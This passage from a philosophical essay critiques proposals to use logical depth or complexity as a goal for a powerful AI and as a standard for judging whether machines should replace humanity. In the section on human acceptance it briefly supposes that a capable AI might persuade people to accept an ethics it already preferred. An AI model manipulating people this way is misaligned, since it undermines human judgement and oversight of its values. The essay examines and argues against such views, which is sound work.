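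The post also suggests a variant that replaces the fastest running time with a weighted average over programs. If the average covers all programs and gives short ones more weight in the usual way, then by Bédard's result it is infinite for every string, and the variant would subtract infinity from infinity.

### The term that stands for humanity

Even with a better formula, the goal would depend mainly on h. The post quotes a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that no simple utility function can replace human morality. He argues that any substitute would need endless patches because it "doesn't contain the source of the instructions you're giving it". The post answers that g does contain the source, because h does. As a description of humanity, h would include DNA, the structure of brains, cultural and technological achievements, and perhaps all of recorded history.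 The writer doesn't claim to know which parts encode human values, but argues that a thorough enough description must contain them somewhere.

A critic replied that h, which the post never defines exactly, "is doing almost all of the work". The critic argued that anyone who could write down h could instruct the machine not to let h cease to exist, and wouldn't need logical depth. The writer answered that describing everything that might matter is easier than working out what is essential about humanity. This is a reasonable defence of a broad h, but it applies equally to the critic's simpler instruction.

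The choice of h also brings in human values. If a is a complete description of an ant colony, D(u) − D(u/a) is just as precise as g, and a supercontroller that maximised it would preserve traces of the ants. The writer chose humanity because the aim was to keep humans in existence. When asked whether a machine maximising g would end up keeping people drugged in pods, the writer said that g was an attempt to describe what a machine would do if it tried to maximise human freedom. Depth was a way of expressing that value mathematically, the idea being that human choices are among the most computationally complex things people do, so a goal based on depth would favour them.

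The same thing happened with the reference machine. A commenter objected that physics and human brains are both inefficient computers, so the quickest way to compute any future would bypass them. The writer replied that logical depth has a "hidden term", the universal machine on which steps are counted, and proposed using one that simulates physics. A shortcut would then require a computer built within our physics to run faster than our physics, which the writer thought impossible.

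The writer proposed this setting to keep human life from being skipped, though it seems neutral because it refers only to natural law. It only partly succeeds, because a chip built inside the simulated physics might do a brain's work in fewer steps than the brain needs. For brains, the writer went back to h and suggested encoding in it whatever we think is important about them. People might then continue as uploads on more efficient hardware.

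The writer calls the use of h a hack and aims for a goal that humans could live with, whereas Vidal and Delahaye claimed to have found an ethics for every intelligent being. As a test of the dilemma, the post confirms that someone who wants a depth-based goal to favour human survival has to put humans into it, and that even this may not be enough.

### Whether the interests have to be human

The phrase "human values" is too narrow for the argument's conclusion. Gell-Mann's judge can be a bird, so a setting may depend on someone's interests without depending on ours. A successionist might welcome this and let the successor judge. But the biologist and the mathematician who judged the four futures disagreed about the civilisation and the computers. Appointing either of them would decide in advance whether the computers should replace the civilisation, and requiring them to agree would leave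 that question unanswered.

An interest also needn't be a moral value. Meteorologists describe the atmosphere by its temperature, pressure and wind because these variables give good forecasts. An AI with no concern for humans might choose the same variables. If every capable forecaster chose the same coarse-graining for this reason, the choice wouldn't depend on anyone's moral opinions. But being able to predict storms well with some variables doesn't imply that the world would be better with more storms. Concluding that a quantity should be as large as possible because measuring it is useful for prediction requires a further premise about what is good.

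Bennett's own reasons for logical depth give the best reply to the second half of the dilemma. He wanted to measure how much history an object is evidence of, and on his measure a forest ranks above static whether or not anyone likes forests. Human fondness is therefore not the only possible reason to rank forests above noise. A defender of the argument can still say that human values enter when someone decides that evidence of a long history makes a thing good.

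The finer settings also have to be chosen. Bennett accepted that dead bodies and pull-tabs count as deep. Someone who values depth because they care about living people and libraries will want a later starting point or a different way of adding things up. Each change moves the measure away from Bennett's factual question and towards that person's values.

Physics might settle some of these choices. Rovelli's couplings are physical facts, though each coarse-graining they define is relative to the system that does the coupling. Algorithmic entropy comes closest to being independent of any observer, but an agent that used it to decide what to save would choose a gram of ice over millions of libraries. Among the measures proposed so far, those that depend least on anyone's interests give rankings that almost nobody would act on. Nobody has proved that this pattern must continue. If someone found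 a physical reason to measure depth on one kind of machine, from one starting point and at one slack, and the result resembled what thoughtful people value, the second half of the dilemma would be much weaker.

### Considered judgements as evidence

A defender can also accept that complexity measures depend on human judgements but deny that this is a fault. Philosophers routinely test moral principles against their judgements about particular cases, and revise whichever seems less secure. They test utilitarianism, for instance, by asking whether it would permit a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five. John Rawls called the state in which principles and judgements agree reflective equilibrium. If this method is legitimate for utilitarianism, it is legitimate for a theory of complexity. Human judgements might also be evidence of something that doesn't depend on humans,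 as touch is evidence of temperature.

This is a good reply, so the dilemma doesn't refute complexity as a value. But the reply restricts how a defender can use the theory. Someone who selects a measure using our judgement that a symphony is better than static can't then dismiss as human bias our judgement that it would be terrible for everyone to die and be replaced by machines. Both are considered judgements, and many people hold the second at least as firmly as the first.

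The method does allow a theory to overturn a firm judgement. Many people once felt sure that animal suffering didn't matter, and arguments changed their minds. A successionist could make a similar case that attachment to our own species is a prejudice. But they would have to explain why this prejudice affects our judgements about extinction and not those about symphonies. They can't do this by pointing to the depth of the successor's civilisation, because the measure of depth already rests on the judgements they want to keep.

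The comparison with temperature also fails here. When touch and a thermometer disagree, physicists can check the thermometer against the expansion of gases and the work an engine does. We have no such third source of evidence when a measure of complexity and our moral judgement disagree about whether to replace humanity. Agreement among many measures wouldn't provide it either, since each measure's designers checked it against similar examples.

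### Complexity as a standard for replacing humanity

Hector Zenil, who studied the outputs of small machines with Delahaye, argues that an AI should adopt only an ethics that humans accept. This avoids the dilemma by giving up the claim Vidal and Delahaye most want to make, that their ethics could suit any valuing agent. Under Zenil's condition, humans may choose the slack, the judge and the rule for adding things up because they like the results.

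Requiring human acceptance raises several problems. Humans disagree, so someone has to decide whose acceptance counts, and a capable AI might persuade people to accept an ethics it already preferred. Requiring acceptance only once would be weak protection, because one generation could accept an ethics that its grandchildren would reject. But if acceptance has to continue, replacing humanity would remove the people who have to give it.

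Zenil's condition makes humans the judges of an AI's ethics. Successionists who appeal to complexity want a standard independent of both humans and machines, by which an impartial observer could compare a human future with a machine future and find the machine future better. The argument from human values shows that the measures proposed so far don't provide one, because the observer would first have to choose what to count as a component, how to add the components up and whose regularities matter. The ranking of the two futures can depend on each of these choices.

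The argument doesn't show that replacing humanity would be wrong. A successionist might instead claim that machines would be happier or wiser than we are, or would treat one another better. Those claims need their own evidence and arguments, but they don't depend on a measure of complexity. The argument also doesn't show that only humans matter. Someone who thinks a forest on an uninhabited planet has value can still think so, and can say openly that this is a judgement about what is good.

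Complexity can also be one value among several. A conservationist might care about the variety of living things as well as human and animal welfare, and choose a biologist's measure because it tracks that variety. They don't have to prove that an extraterrestrial would choose the same measure, just as people who value friendship don't have to prove that an extraterrestrial would value it too. They can use the measure to decide which of two wetlands to protect, and set it aside when it gives a high score to something they find worthless, such as a larger Bitcoin ledger.

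People who value complexity in this way still have to defend that value to those who don't share it. Suppose the conservationist wants to flood a village to create a wetland rich in species. The villagers can accept every number in the biologist's report and still ask why that variety should count for more than their homes. The conservationist might reply that the species exist nowhere else and that the village can move. The villagers can weigh those reasons against what they would lose, but they would have no reasons to weigh if the conservationist claimed that the measure settled the matter.
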